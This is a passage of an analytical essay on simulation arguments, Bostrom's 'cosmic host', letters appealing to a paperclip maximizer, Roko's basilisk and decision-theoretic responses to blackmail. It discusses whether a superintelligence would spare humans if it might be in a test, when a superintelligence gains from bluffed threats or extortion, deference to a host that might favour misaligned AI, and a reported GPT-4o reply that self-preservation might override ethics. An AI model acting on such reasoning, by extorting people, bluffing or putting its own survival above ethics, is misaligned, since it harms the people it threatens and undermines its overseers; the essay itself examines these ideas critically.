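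Nobody knows that she is at such a party, but Hanson thinks decisions should depend on an average over all the worlds a person might be in, weighted by their probabilities. If most of the possible simulations favour the same conduct, she has some reason to adopt it without knowing which she is in. He gives several pieces of advice:

- Live more for today, because many simulations would end before their inhabitants' history does.
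- Care less about distant people, because very simple programs may be playing them, like film extras who mumble "peas and carrots" in crowd scenes.
- Make the world look likely to become rich, because the simulators' own history ended in wealth and they may lose interest in a world that diverges from it.
- Try to take part in pivotal events, and perhaps to prolong them, because the simulation might end soon afterwards.
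- Be dramatic, in ways that people of any era would enjoy. Martyrdom might even be good for you if it made your story so compelling that other people wanted to simulate it too.
- Keep famous people happy and interested in you, because the simulators may be playing them.
- Live a life that the simulators would praise, in case they like to play a moral God.

Only the last of these concerns rewards and punishments for moral conduct. Hanson admits we would have to work out what kind of morality appeals to people willing to play God, and he suspects they wouldn't emphasise humility much. A praiseworthy life might also conflict with his other advice, since his examples of dramatic behaviour include being violent, and he recommends caring less about strangers, which few moral codes do. He says each recommendation holds only if all else is equal.

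Bostrom thinks that Hanson's points may well be sound but are quite weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them. He advises doing roughly what we should do if we weren't simulated, such as brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals.

The effects might be weak. Suppose that a person has a 20% chance of being simulated and that one simulation in ten will stop before she retires. The possibility of simulation then adds only two percentage points to the chance that she will never spend her savings, so she should still save. Hanson's advice also assumes that the simulators have human tastes, but a paperclip maximizer collecting statistics would not value entertainment.

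### Deference without fear

A person might defer to a more powerful being out of respect. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues for this attitude towards the cosmic host, meaning any entities whose preferences and agreements "dominate at the largest scale". They might be simulators, superintelligences, galaxy-sized civilizations, gods or some mixture.

He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could exist. If we are simulated, there is at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes, and a god would count as a host too.

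These possibilities give the host very different amounts of power over us. A simulator could switch us off, but a civilization in another universe couldn't physically affect anything here. It could still influence us indirectly if it controlled something elsewhere that we cared about and treated it according to its predictions of our behavior. This is the acausal route again, and a host could use it for rewards as well as threats. We might also come within a distant host's reach later, by meeting it in space or by building a superintelligence that joins it. The size of the universe makes it likely that a host exists, but much of that likelihood comes from hosts too far away to punish us directly.

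A host that could control us might care what we do and still choose not to interfere. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it, but they might think this disrespectful and leave the choice to the child. A simulator's silence therefore doesn't prove that it is indifferent, though it does make the simulator hard to obey.

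The members of the host might have developed norms, as nations developed the Geneva Conventions. These norms might have arisen because the members came to want similar things as they matured, or because they coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom says we would have two kinds of reason to respect such norms, one of which is prudential, since the host might treat us better if we did. A person who complies only for that reason is appeasing the host.

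The other kind is moral and doesn't depend on punishment. Bostrom describes a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to get her way. A new immigrant may have a moral reason to obey a mildly harmful law even when nobody would catch her breaking it. If there are objective moral truths, we might also defer to the host because it knows more about them, since it knows vastly more than we do about almost everything else. Or the host's norms might be part of what morality consists of.

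Bostrom's examples are persuasive partly because nobody in them asks for anything terrible. A guest should probably follow the house rules even when they seem odd, but not if the host asks her to help him hurt another guest. If a hostile superintelligence belongs to the cosmic host, we would need some reason to think it deserves deference, beyond its ability to enforce it. Bostrom doesn't claim that power alone confers a right to deference, but he lists "more powerful civilizations have more votes" among the possible rules for sharing influence, and warns us against insisting on whichever rule seems fairest to us.

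He is more specific than most writers about what the host might want. He suggests it might want us to build a superintelligence, which would be better than we are at working out the cosmic norms and would have far more power to act on them. If the superintelligence was fully loyal to the host and concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, it would shut itself down, so letting us build it would carry little risk for the host. The host might therefore dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build one.

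Bostrom illustrates this with two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms, and rivals will catch up if it waits too long. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium. He thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because attitudes might harden and the agencies enforcing it might grow stronger. The host might accept the developer's pause but object to the moratorium.

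Bostrom expects the host to care most about whether a new superintelligence is cooperative. That might favour solving the alignment problem, or making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Human goals are fairly easy to satisfy, because most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that shares those goals might be willing to leave most of the universe to others.

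But Bostrom also considers that nearly all failures of alignment might produce AIs with the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might want our attempt at alignment to fail too, so that we would build another AI like them. If we deferred to that host, we would help create a superintelligence that cared about the host's goals instead of ours. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, and he concedes that without a message from the host, our own thinking about morality may be our only guide to what it thinks.

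*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines Bostrom's argument as a series of assumptions that build on one another. According to a summary of the paper, Bostrom needs better support for his assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens tend to expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. If such minds don't come to think alike, there may be many powerful beings and no common norms to respect.

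### A letter to the paperclip maximizer

Miller and Turchin published their letter on 4 July 2025. They accept that a paperclip maximizer has no mercy to appeal to, and try to persuade it that human beings would be useful. They ask it to keep the simulation running and to improve human minds as far as it considers safe. In return, they offer several services:

- People might notice its blind spots. AlphaZero, a program that played Go better than any human, blundered when researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board.
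- People could look for weaknesses in its plans before a real enemy finds them.
- It could practise diplomacy on us before it meets aliens, who might judge it by how it treated us.
- In other branches of reality, humans who had avoided building a paperclip maximizer might make some paperclips for it if they predicted that it would treat its simulated humans well.

One of the letter's authors writes that after a stroke he felt his thinking was intact, but he asked people he trusted to watch for lapses. He suggests that the machine would be wise to do the same.

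Miller and Turchin say they are not completely sure the machine exists. If it wants them to start working for it, they would welcome an unmistakable sign, such as a large boost to their wealth, health or intelligence. They admit that this request is selfish. If the machine decides to end the simulation, they ask it first to reveal its goals and make them clever enough to write a better appeal. If that appeal also fails, they ask for a painless end.

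Proponents of appeasement argue that extending the simulation would take almost no resources compared with what the machine has already used. That may be true of one simulation, but they also expect the machine to receive many similar petitions, and granting them all would take far more. A machine capable of simulating humanity could probably also create critics much better than us at finding its mistakes.

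Another problem with improving our minds is that any help from the machine would spoil its results, because it is supposed to be finding out what unassisted humans will build. A reader of the letter pointed out that the machine could grant favours only where they made no difference to history and no scientist or journalist would record them. The reader asked whether the petitioners would be willing to live in such "dark corners", or to give up their gifts whenever they left. If the machine reads the letter at all, the requests for a final hearing and a painless end are the most likely to succeed, because it would already have its results by then.

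Turchin and Miller had both written to superintelligences before. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tries to persuade a future paperclip maximizer that preserving human lives would serve its interests, and Miller published *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* with three others in 2023. These earlier appeals could plausibly reach their intended readers, because developers train AI systems on text from the internet. The 2023 letter invites people to share copies for this purpose.

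### Would a superintelligence fear its own simulators?

Miller and Turchin also warn the paperclip maximizer that somebody may be simulating it and might judge it by how it treats us. Others have developed this into an argument that a newly built superintelligence would spare humanity in case it is being tested.

*You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* describes how people might run the test. If humanity survives and has friendly superintelligences to help, it can simulate AIs whose goals conflict with ours and see what they do. An AI passes if it makes sure neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. Its creators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI fails if it harms people, or if it starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before it has made itself safe. At best, it can then expect a server to run on. A real AI that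 considers this possibility won't know whether it is in one of the tests.

Suppose the AI values all planets equally and would give up only the Earth by sparing humanity. Let s be the chance that it is in the test. Sparing us brings it an expected gain of 10s planets and an expected loss of 1 − s planets, so it should spare us if s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Sparing us might require the AI to give up much less than a planet. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost none of its power. In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, one user argued that the AI would surely assign a probability higher than that fraction to the possibility that somebody was testing its willingness to spare its makers. Comparing the two numbers directly makes sense only if passing the test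 is worth about as much to the AI as everything it could do with the Sun.

The main objection is that the AI may have far more to gain if it isn't being tested. Suppose it could take over a galaxy with 100 billion planets, and leaving humans alive would create a one-in-a-billion chance that it lost them all, perhaps because we built a rival. Sparing us would then lose it an average of 100 planets, in addition to the Earth. It should now spare us only if 10s is greater than 101 × (1 − s), which means it must be at least 91% sure that it is being tested.

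Defenders answer that the AI could let us live and still prevent us from building a rival. One participant in the discussion drew the odd conclusion that a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare us, because we would pose less of a risk to it. Another critic objected that the AI wouldn't know what the test was for, and that its simulators might want to see how efficiently it could use every atom on Earth, including ours. The defender thought the builders of such a test would much more plausibly want the AI to spare its makers. That is a reasonable guess if the testers are human, but the AI can't be sure they are.

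In *How I Learned To Stop Worrying And Love The Shoggoth*, Peter Merel tries to avoid these calculations by arguing that an AI does better by behaving ethically whether or not it is simulated. If it is, its simulators want to learn from it, and are less likely to include it in future simulations if it behaves badly. If it isn't, behaving ethically helps it learn from others and win their trust. This would give the AI an argument like Pascal's simplest one, because cooperating would be better in either case.

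Merel relies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players who meet repeatedly can do well by cooperating because each can punish the other later for defecting. This is a good reason for AIs of similar strength to cooperate with one another, but a much weaker reason for a superintelligence to cooperate with humans, who may have no way to punish it. A critic also asked why an AI that saw how humans suffer in its world would conclude that its simulators cared about human welfare. Miller and Turchin take such suffering as evidence of an indifferent simulator, and it would be evidence for the AI as well.

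Merel put his argument to several language models and reported that Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o generally endorsed it. When he raised a possible threat to the AI's existence, GPT-4o replied that self-preservation might then override ethics. These answers are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

The fear of simulators may influence people more than the machines it is meant to restrain, because a person who behaves decently in case somebody is watching usually gives up little, while a superintelligence might give up a galaxy. If the fear did restrain machines, it would presumably also restrain any superintelligence that runs our world, and we would have less need to appease that superintelligence.

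### What each version tells a person to do

Some writers base their advice on the danger of shutdown instead of the prospect of reward. Greene, for example, warns in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* against running simulations and against testing whether we are in one. Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid such tests. He compares trying to hack the simulation to trying to cause a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it can't work and would be even more foolish if it could. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* uses the simulation argument, much as Saad does, to question whether the far future should take priority.

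| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2003 paper | Behave morally, including towards anyone you simulate |
| Hanson | Live for today, be entertaining and praiseworthy, and please famous people |
| Bostrom on the cosmic host | Be humble, and build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms |
| Miller and Turchin | Offer to be useful, and ask for mercy on practical grounds |
| *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* | Promise to test AIs in simulations and reward those that spare people |
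| *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* | Avoid running simulations or testing whether you are in one |
| *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* | Give more weight to helping others soon |
| Roko's threat | Give all your spare money to reducing existential risk |

Nobody could follow all of these instructions, because they conflict. A donor who feared Roko's superintelligence would give all she could to reducing existential risk, while one who expected the simulation to end soon would give to relieve suffering now. Bostrom recommends humility to anyone who hopes to please the cosmic host, but Hanson doubts that simulators who play God would value it. People who promised to reward simulated AIs would have to run the kind of simulation that Greene thinks might get us shut down.

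The instructions conflict most seriously over whether to build a superintelligence at all. A permanent worldwide ban would reassure Prinz's simulators, who destroy their creations before they can become rivals. It would disappoint a cosmic host hoping for a new member. If *Our Reality* is right about who runs our world, the ban would end the simulation.

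## The case for refusing its threats

Even someone who knew exactly what a superintelligence wanted might do better to refuse. An agent that makes threats to get something has no reason to threaten people who won't give in, so those who would refuse may be safer than those who would obey.

### Why punish when it is too late?

The usual objection to Roko's argument in 2010 was that a superintelligence would waste resources by punishing people for not helping to create it, since it would already exist.

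If the superintelligence follows causal decision theory, this almost settles the matter. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that real threats often involve signals to third parties, and a superintelligence might still punish people who had ignored it so that everyone still alive would obey its next demand. A machine that powerful, though, would have little need for obedience and could get it by threatening living people directly.

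An agent that follows a logical decision theory can choose a whole policy, so it may still decide to punish people if enough of them would predict this and yield. Suppose that each person who yields brings the superintelligence a benefit B, that punishing each person who refuses costs it k, and that a share y of people yield. Its average gain per person is then:

y × B − (1 − y) × k

This is positive when y is greater than k/(B + k). If B is 100 and k is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Out of 1,000 people, 48 who yield bring in 4,800, and punishing the other 952 uses up 4,760. So the policy can produce a net gain even when more than 95% of people refuse.

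The threshold depends on how much the threatener loses by punishing. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, one person can destroy another's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. A policy of making and carrying out such threats is profitable only if more than a third of victims give in. A superintelligence might need very few resources to punish someone. If k were 0.01, the policy would be worthwhile even if only one person in 10,000 gave in. The objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore weak on its own. It is stronger against Roko's superintelligence, which cares about human welfare and would have to count the victims' suffering as a loss. If that raised k to 1,000, 91% of people would have to give in for the policy to be worthwhile.

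The calculation should also include people who respond to the threat by opposing the machine. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 yield, which gains the machine 10,000 units of value, and that punishing the other 900 uses up 4,500. The machine is then 5,500 ahead. But if the threat makes 60 of those 900 angry enough to work against it, and each sets it back by 100, it loses another 6,000 and ends up 500 worse off than if it had threatened nobody. Roko reacted to the threat by arguing that nobody should build such a machine.

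### A bluff would pay better

A superintelligence could get people's help without really punishing anyone, although the calculation so far has assumed otherwise. People help because of what they expect it to do, and they finish helping before they can find out whether they were right. In the example without the angry opponents, the superintelligence gains 5,500 if it punishes people and the full 10,000 if they wrongly expect it to. Unless everybody yields, an undetectable bluff always gains it more, because carrying out punishments reduces the gain.

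Real punishment is therefore worthwhile for the machine only if people can tell it from a bluff. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 would yield to a machine that was really going to punish those who refused. Punishing them is the better choice for the machine only if fewer than 55 would yield to a bluff, so almost half of the people it frightens would have to see through a false threat. The readers who had nightmares in 2010 could not have told the difference. They would have been just as frightened whether or not any future machine was going to punish them, so their fear gave it no reason to carry out the threat.

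Yudkowsky made this argument in 2014. He compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player most wants to defect while the other cooperates. For the superintelligence, defecting means letting people believe that it will punish them and then not doing so. He thought that two AIs might be able to rule out defection if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. But as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to become vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He also saw no reason to try, since success would only give the blackmailer a motive to carry out its threat.

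He added that he was withholding other obstacles in case the reasoning he had given was flawed. Nobody else can judge those, but the ones he published are enough to make the threat very doubtful.

A defender of Roko's argument might reply that we often predict a policy without understanding the mind behind it. A burglar, for example, can expect to go to prison without knowing how the judge thinks, because other burglars went to prison and the court wants to deter future ones. But we have no record of what superintelligences do to people who ignored them, and once Roko's superintelligence exists, punishing people can't encourage anyone to create it.

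The same problem affects the version of the threat in which you might be a copy made by the superintelligence. This is frightening only if you think it would make the copies. Making them would use computing power, and people who lived before it existed couldn't tell whether it had made any. So a superintelligence that wanted to frighten them would do best to let them worry about copies without running any.

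### Refusing as a policy

In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also gave a rule for dealing with distant superintelligences: accept every trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. He thought the rule was obviously right, though he had no formal proof. He also suggested that a friendly superintelligence could cancel out whatever a blackmailer gained, making blackmail pointless.

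Yudkowsky and Soares later worked through an example they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that, if published, would ruin both her and her victim, costing each $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She doesn't want to be ruined, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then gets a letter announcing that the program is running.

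Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she has good reason to start the program. A functional decision theorist would refuse even with the letter in her hand. She reasons that if her decision procedure led her to refuse, an accurate blackmailer would have predicted it and never written to her, and because she would refuse, she doesn't get the letter.

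A blackmailer who makes mistakes will sometimes write to people who refuse. These are the average losses in the example:

| Chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Refusing is better if the error rate is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say the functional decision theorist would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but they seem to have meant 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing loses only $110 on average.

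So functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat only when the chance of such a mistake is smaller than the demand divided by the punishment. With the earlier figures of 10 for complying and 1,000 for being punished, a person should refuse if the error rate is below 1%. If the punishment rises to a billion, the rate must be below one in 100 million. A threatener can therefore weaken the case for refusing by making the punishment worse. But a superintelligence would probably be much better than a human blackmailer at recognising people who won't comply.

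Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a way to exploit evidential decision theorists without a threat. A woman hears that her house may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who gets this letter pays, because paying would prove that her house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether she has them. If half of such houses have termites, people who would pay lose $500 more on average than people who wouldn't.

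Someone might appease a simulator by sacrificing a great deal because making the sacrifice would be a good sign about what sort of simulator she has. If the sacrifice has no effect on the simulator, and the simulator's behaviour doesn't depend on a prediction of it, she gains encouraging evidence about the simulator but doesn't improve how it treats her.

### Refusing when ruin is certain

Refusing blackmail is easier to approve of before the threat arrives. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer a single dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but can make mistakes, and the victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Even if people who refuse rarely face blackmail, she is already facing it, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."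 He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises that the other accepts.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn. He thinks that under any plausible theory, people should choose the best outcome when they know for certain what each choice will bring.

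Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this family, replied that we should judge a policy by how well it does from the start, before anyone knows what the predictor has done. A person whose policy is to take the left box will almost always find it empty and keep her $100. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a trillion trillion dollars, the risk of it would amount to an average loss of only a dollar. Demski also argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should explain how people come to face it. With that explanation, the disaster is an extremely rare result of a policy that otherwise saves money.

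Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take the left box. A real person who sees one then knows that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and even a logical decision theorist can take the right box and live. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, the real person can't tell whether she is the simulated one, and taking the left box may keep the bomb out of the real left box. A defender of functional decision theory similarly suggested, against Schwarz, that somebody who refuses to pay may only be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's mind. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real. This answer is good if the blackmailer has merely thought about him, but weaker if the predictor runs a full simulation.

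The critics also dispute that followers of functional decision theory do better. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Schwarz grants that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over a whole lifetime if they followed the theory, but he gives an example in which they do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under the theory he has children and is miserable.

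Still, both critics agree that being known as someone who refuses can be valuable. MacAskill would judge acts and characters separately, so paying the blackmailer may be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who wouldn't pay. Schwarz would design an agent who follows causal decision theory but is vengeful enough that she would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit. Refusing is then rational for her, and blackmailers will leave her alone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that such refusals are a way of cooperating with one's past self and don't need a new theory of rational choice.

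The dispute is about what to do after receiving a threat, and no one has received one from a future superintelligence. A person who worries about Roko's basilisk can still decide whether to be someone who gives in to threats. Her decision might also affect the superintelligence causally, since it will come later and can read about how people responded to the idea. If it finds that threats of this kind mostly failed, it will have less reason to expect them to work.

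### Who commits first?

The mechanical blackmailer leaves people alone if she knows they will refuse to pay. This gives everybody a reason to become a refuser, so a more ruthless blackmailer might commit herself to ruining everybody who doesn't pay, including those she knows will refuse.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes where this can lead for agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not how those choices arose. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputations. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has a huge advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, since the other must swerve or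 die. If both do this at once, both die.

Which agent commits first depends on whether each makes its commitment before or after learning of the other's, not on which acts earlier in time. A superintelligence built a century from now could therefore come first if a person worked out what it was committed to before deciding how to respond. This gives people a reason to decide against yielding before they think about such a machine in any detail.

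Committing early is also dangerous, because the agent has had little time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each modified themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but that use slightly different formulas from bargaining theory to decide which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and neither can back down from the war that follows. Kokotajlo once resolved to bind himself to the kind of policy that logical decision theories recommend, and is now glad he couldn't.

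Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get into such races. Suppose he and another player are dividing $10, which he thinks they should split equally, and she threatens to leave them both with nothing unless she gets $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below five in six. She would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so she would gain nothing by demanding more than her fair share, however early she committed to it. Similarly, if enough people refuse to help a superintelligence, it gains nothing from a policy of punishing those who refuse. With B at 100 and k at 5, the policy leaves it worse off if fewer than 4.8% of people yield, so not everyone has to refuse.

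Kokotajlo agreed with this reasoning but wasn't confident that the AIs people actually build will follow it. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that a solution exists. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general theory. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist this sort of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw.

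Someone who refuses threats can also face an agent that has already committed to punishing her. Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can use threats to exploit a person who never gives in, but an agent that carries out its threat at a loss to itself can still hurt her. It may have made that commitment when it expected most people to give in.

Commitment races are a serious problem for superintelligences that have to deal with one another. Kokotajlo says that bluffing is impossible in these races because the agents can observe one another's thoughts. But people can't observe a superintelligence's thoughts. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out her steering wheel gains nothing unless the other driver sees her do it. A superintelligence that doesn't exist yet can't show people anything, so a commitment to punish them would gain it no more than a bluff.

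### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of accepting trades and refusing threats is useful only to someone who can tell them apart, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most recent work on coercion follows Robert Nozick's 1969 essay in starting from the victim's situation, and typically compares a proposal with a baseline, meaning how things stood before it. A gunman who demands your wallet is making a threat because he would leave you worse off than if you had never met him.

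The baseline is hard to choose. Nozick used the normal course of events. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout from a university ethics course, Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than normal but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a baseline that leaves out the proposer's own contribution.

In some cases, no baseline looks natural. *extortion and trade negotiations* describes two people, one with water and one with food, who will both die if they can't agree on a trade. If the baseline is that both die, any trade is a generous offer. If the baseline is a trade that keeps both alive, holding out for more starts to look like extortion. The same post considers a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. If he followed them to get the pictures, this is plainly blackmail. If they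 wandered into a picture of something else, he may only be charging a fee for suppressing it. An intermediate case is that he spends his time in places where such couples tend to meet.

One participant in these discussions proposed a test that needs no baseline. A proposal is extortion if you would be better off with a reputation for always refusing such proposals, and trade if you would be better off with a reputation for accepting them. A shopkeeper benefits from being known to pay his suppliers, but not from being known to pay gangsters. By this test, Roko's superintelligence is an extortionist, since it would have no reason to punish people who were known to ignore it.

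The test is harder to apply to a simulator. Suppose a simulator says it will switch off our world unless we do something for it. Without the simulator we would never have existed, so even a short life on harsh terms might count as a gift. Another commenter's example is more helpful. A man who loves loud music agrees to turn it down if his neighbour gives him $10. A second man plays loud music only so that his neighbour will pay him to stop. Both neighbours face the same choice, but a reputation for paying would attract people like the second man. Similarly, a simulator that needs its computer for something else might be offering us a fair trade. One that would be happy to keep our world running, and talks of switching it off only because that frightens us, is extorting us. People inside the simulation would find it very hard to tell which kind they faced.

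### Refusing a simulator

A simulator doesn't need us to predict it, because it could write its demand across the sky and hurt somebody to prove that it was serious. The argument about bluffing is therefore much weaker against a simulator than against a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. Punishing us might also take too little effort to deter a simulator. It may be able to torment a person by changing a few lines of a program it is already running, in which case almost any success would make a policy of punishment worthwhile.

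But the simulator could also predict us better than any other blackmailer. It could save a copy of our world, make its demand, see what happened, and then start again from the copy. If we always refused, it would learn that threats were useless. Functional decision theory recommends refusal most firmly in this situation, because the simulator would hardly ever be wrong about who would give in. The people in the trial runs might still suffer, and any of us could be in one, so refusing can involve a real sacrifice.

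Refusing a simulator's threats discourages it only if it wants something from us that it can't just take, so refusal would make no difference to a simulator that fears us or enjoys our pain. A simulator that rewarded people for being decent would be making an offer rather than a threat, so people who refuse threats could still accept it.

The lack of any demand so far is only weak evidence against Roko's superintelligence, which couldn't speak to us. The silence is stronger evidence against an extortionate simulator, which could speak to us at any time and would gain nothing by keeping its demand secret.

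If a demand did arrive, even people who side with Schwarz might refuse it. The victim in his example should pay her dollar because she knows nobody will ever put her in the same position again, but a simulator could come back the next day and ask for more.

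## The case for ignoring it: rival demands and tiny probabilities

Whatever her view on threats, a person might ignore a hostile superintelligence because she has no more reason to obey it than to disobey it, or because she thinks the chance that obedience would save her is too small to act on. Philosophers developed both ideas in arguments about God.

### The many-gods objection

Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by saying that an imam could reason the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with two gods, Yahweh and Allah, each of whom infinitely rewards his own worshippers and infinitely punishes the other's. Pascal's argument works equally well for either god, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

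An unbeliever still seems worse off than either kind of worshipper, because she loses out whichever god exists. Critics of the wager have therefore added the Professor's God, who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. Nobody has to think that he exists for the objection to work, because if rewards are infinite, any chance of his existing gives scepticism an infinite expected reward too.

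Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this version of the objection is too ambitious. He imagines two lottery tickets and an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one. Somebody draws a marble, and the first ticket wins if it is black, the second if it is white. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, but anyone would choose the first. So probabilities must matter even when the prize is vast, and a god who favours sceptics defeats the wager only if he is about as likely as Pascal's God.

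Duncan argues that nobody can show that a god who saves only sceptics is less likely than a god who saves only Christians. The New Testament is some evidence for the second god, though Duncan considers it very weak, and there is no scripture about the first. But it would be strange for a good god to give people too little evidence and then save only those who believed anyway. It would be slightly less strange for him to save those who respected the lack of evidence. Both gods are extremely unlikely, and Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh the scriptural evidence against this moral argument precisely enough to detect a 0.001% difference in their likelihood.

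### Rival superintelligences

A superintelligence can have rivals too. One possible superintelligence might punish people who did not help to create it, as Roko's would, another might punish people who did help, and a third might punish anyone who helped out of fear.

Roko's own reasoning gives a superintelligence a motive for something very similar to punishing its helpers, even though that sounds contrived. If a superintelligence gains by existing sooner, it loses when a competitor arrives first and stops anyone from building it, so giving money to one project may hinder the others. Any machine that would punish people for failing to help it therefore has much the same reason to punish people who helped a competitor. Yudkowsky thought a friendly superintelligence could make blackmail unprofitable, and a machine that punishes fear might have the same aim, though its method would be brutal.

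Let p1 be the chance that a superintelligence will punish a person only if she refuses to comply, and p2 the chance that one will punish her only if she complies. If the punishment would lose her H and complying costs her c, complying is worthwhile only if:

(p1 − p2) × H > c

In effect, p2 was zero in the earlier calculations. Suppose instead that H is 10^12, p1 is 1.0 × 10^-9 (one in a billion), and complying means a loss of 10.

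| p2 | Expected gain from complying | After subtracting the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 0.9 × 10^-9 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.99 × 10^-9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.0 × 10^-9 | 0 | −10 |
| 1.1 × 10^-9 | −100 | −110 |

If the first superintelligence has no rivals, complying is a very good choice. If it has rivals, complying is a good choice when p2 is 0.9 × 10^-9 but a bad one when p2 is 1.1 × 10^-9. To choose correctly, she would have to know how p1 and p2 compare to within about 1%, and nobody can estimate either to within a factor of a thousand.

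A worse punishment doesn't make the decision easier. If H rises to 10^15 for both machines, she stands to gain or lose 100,000 instead of 100, but she still doesn't know which. With only one superintelligence, by contrast, somebody could always strengthen the argument for complying by describing a worse punishment.

The chance that a superintelligence will punish people who comply out of fear makes complying even worse. If p2 is 0.9 × 10^-9 and this chance is 0.2 × 10^-9, the expected gain of 100 becomes a loss of 100. This superintelligence wouldn't punish someone who would have given the money anyway, so the loss falls only on the people the threat was meant to persuade.

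These possibilities need not cancel exactly. If a person thinks p2 is as likely to be 1.1 × 10^-9 as 0.9 × 10^-9, the average difference between p1 and p2 is zero and complying just loses her 10. But if she leans even slightly towards the lower figure, a large enough H means she should comply. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the chances of infinite value always balanced exactly, and that anyone who takes such tiny chances seriously should constantly look for slight imbalances and act on them.

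Duncan would reply that nobody is entitled to an opinion about differences that small. This seems right, but expected utility needs a definite probability for every outcome, and a person who says she can't compare p1 with p2 is admitting that she doesn't have one. She can then say that the calculation gives her no reason to comply, but the only reason it gives her to refuse is that refusing avoids the certain loss of 10.

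### Are some demands likelier than others?

A defender of appeasement can answer that some kinds of superintelligence are much likelier than others, because developers build AI for particular purposes. An AI could also achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more computing power and wasn't switched off. So even if we can't predict a superintelligence's goals, we might guess that it would want people to have supported AI research.

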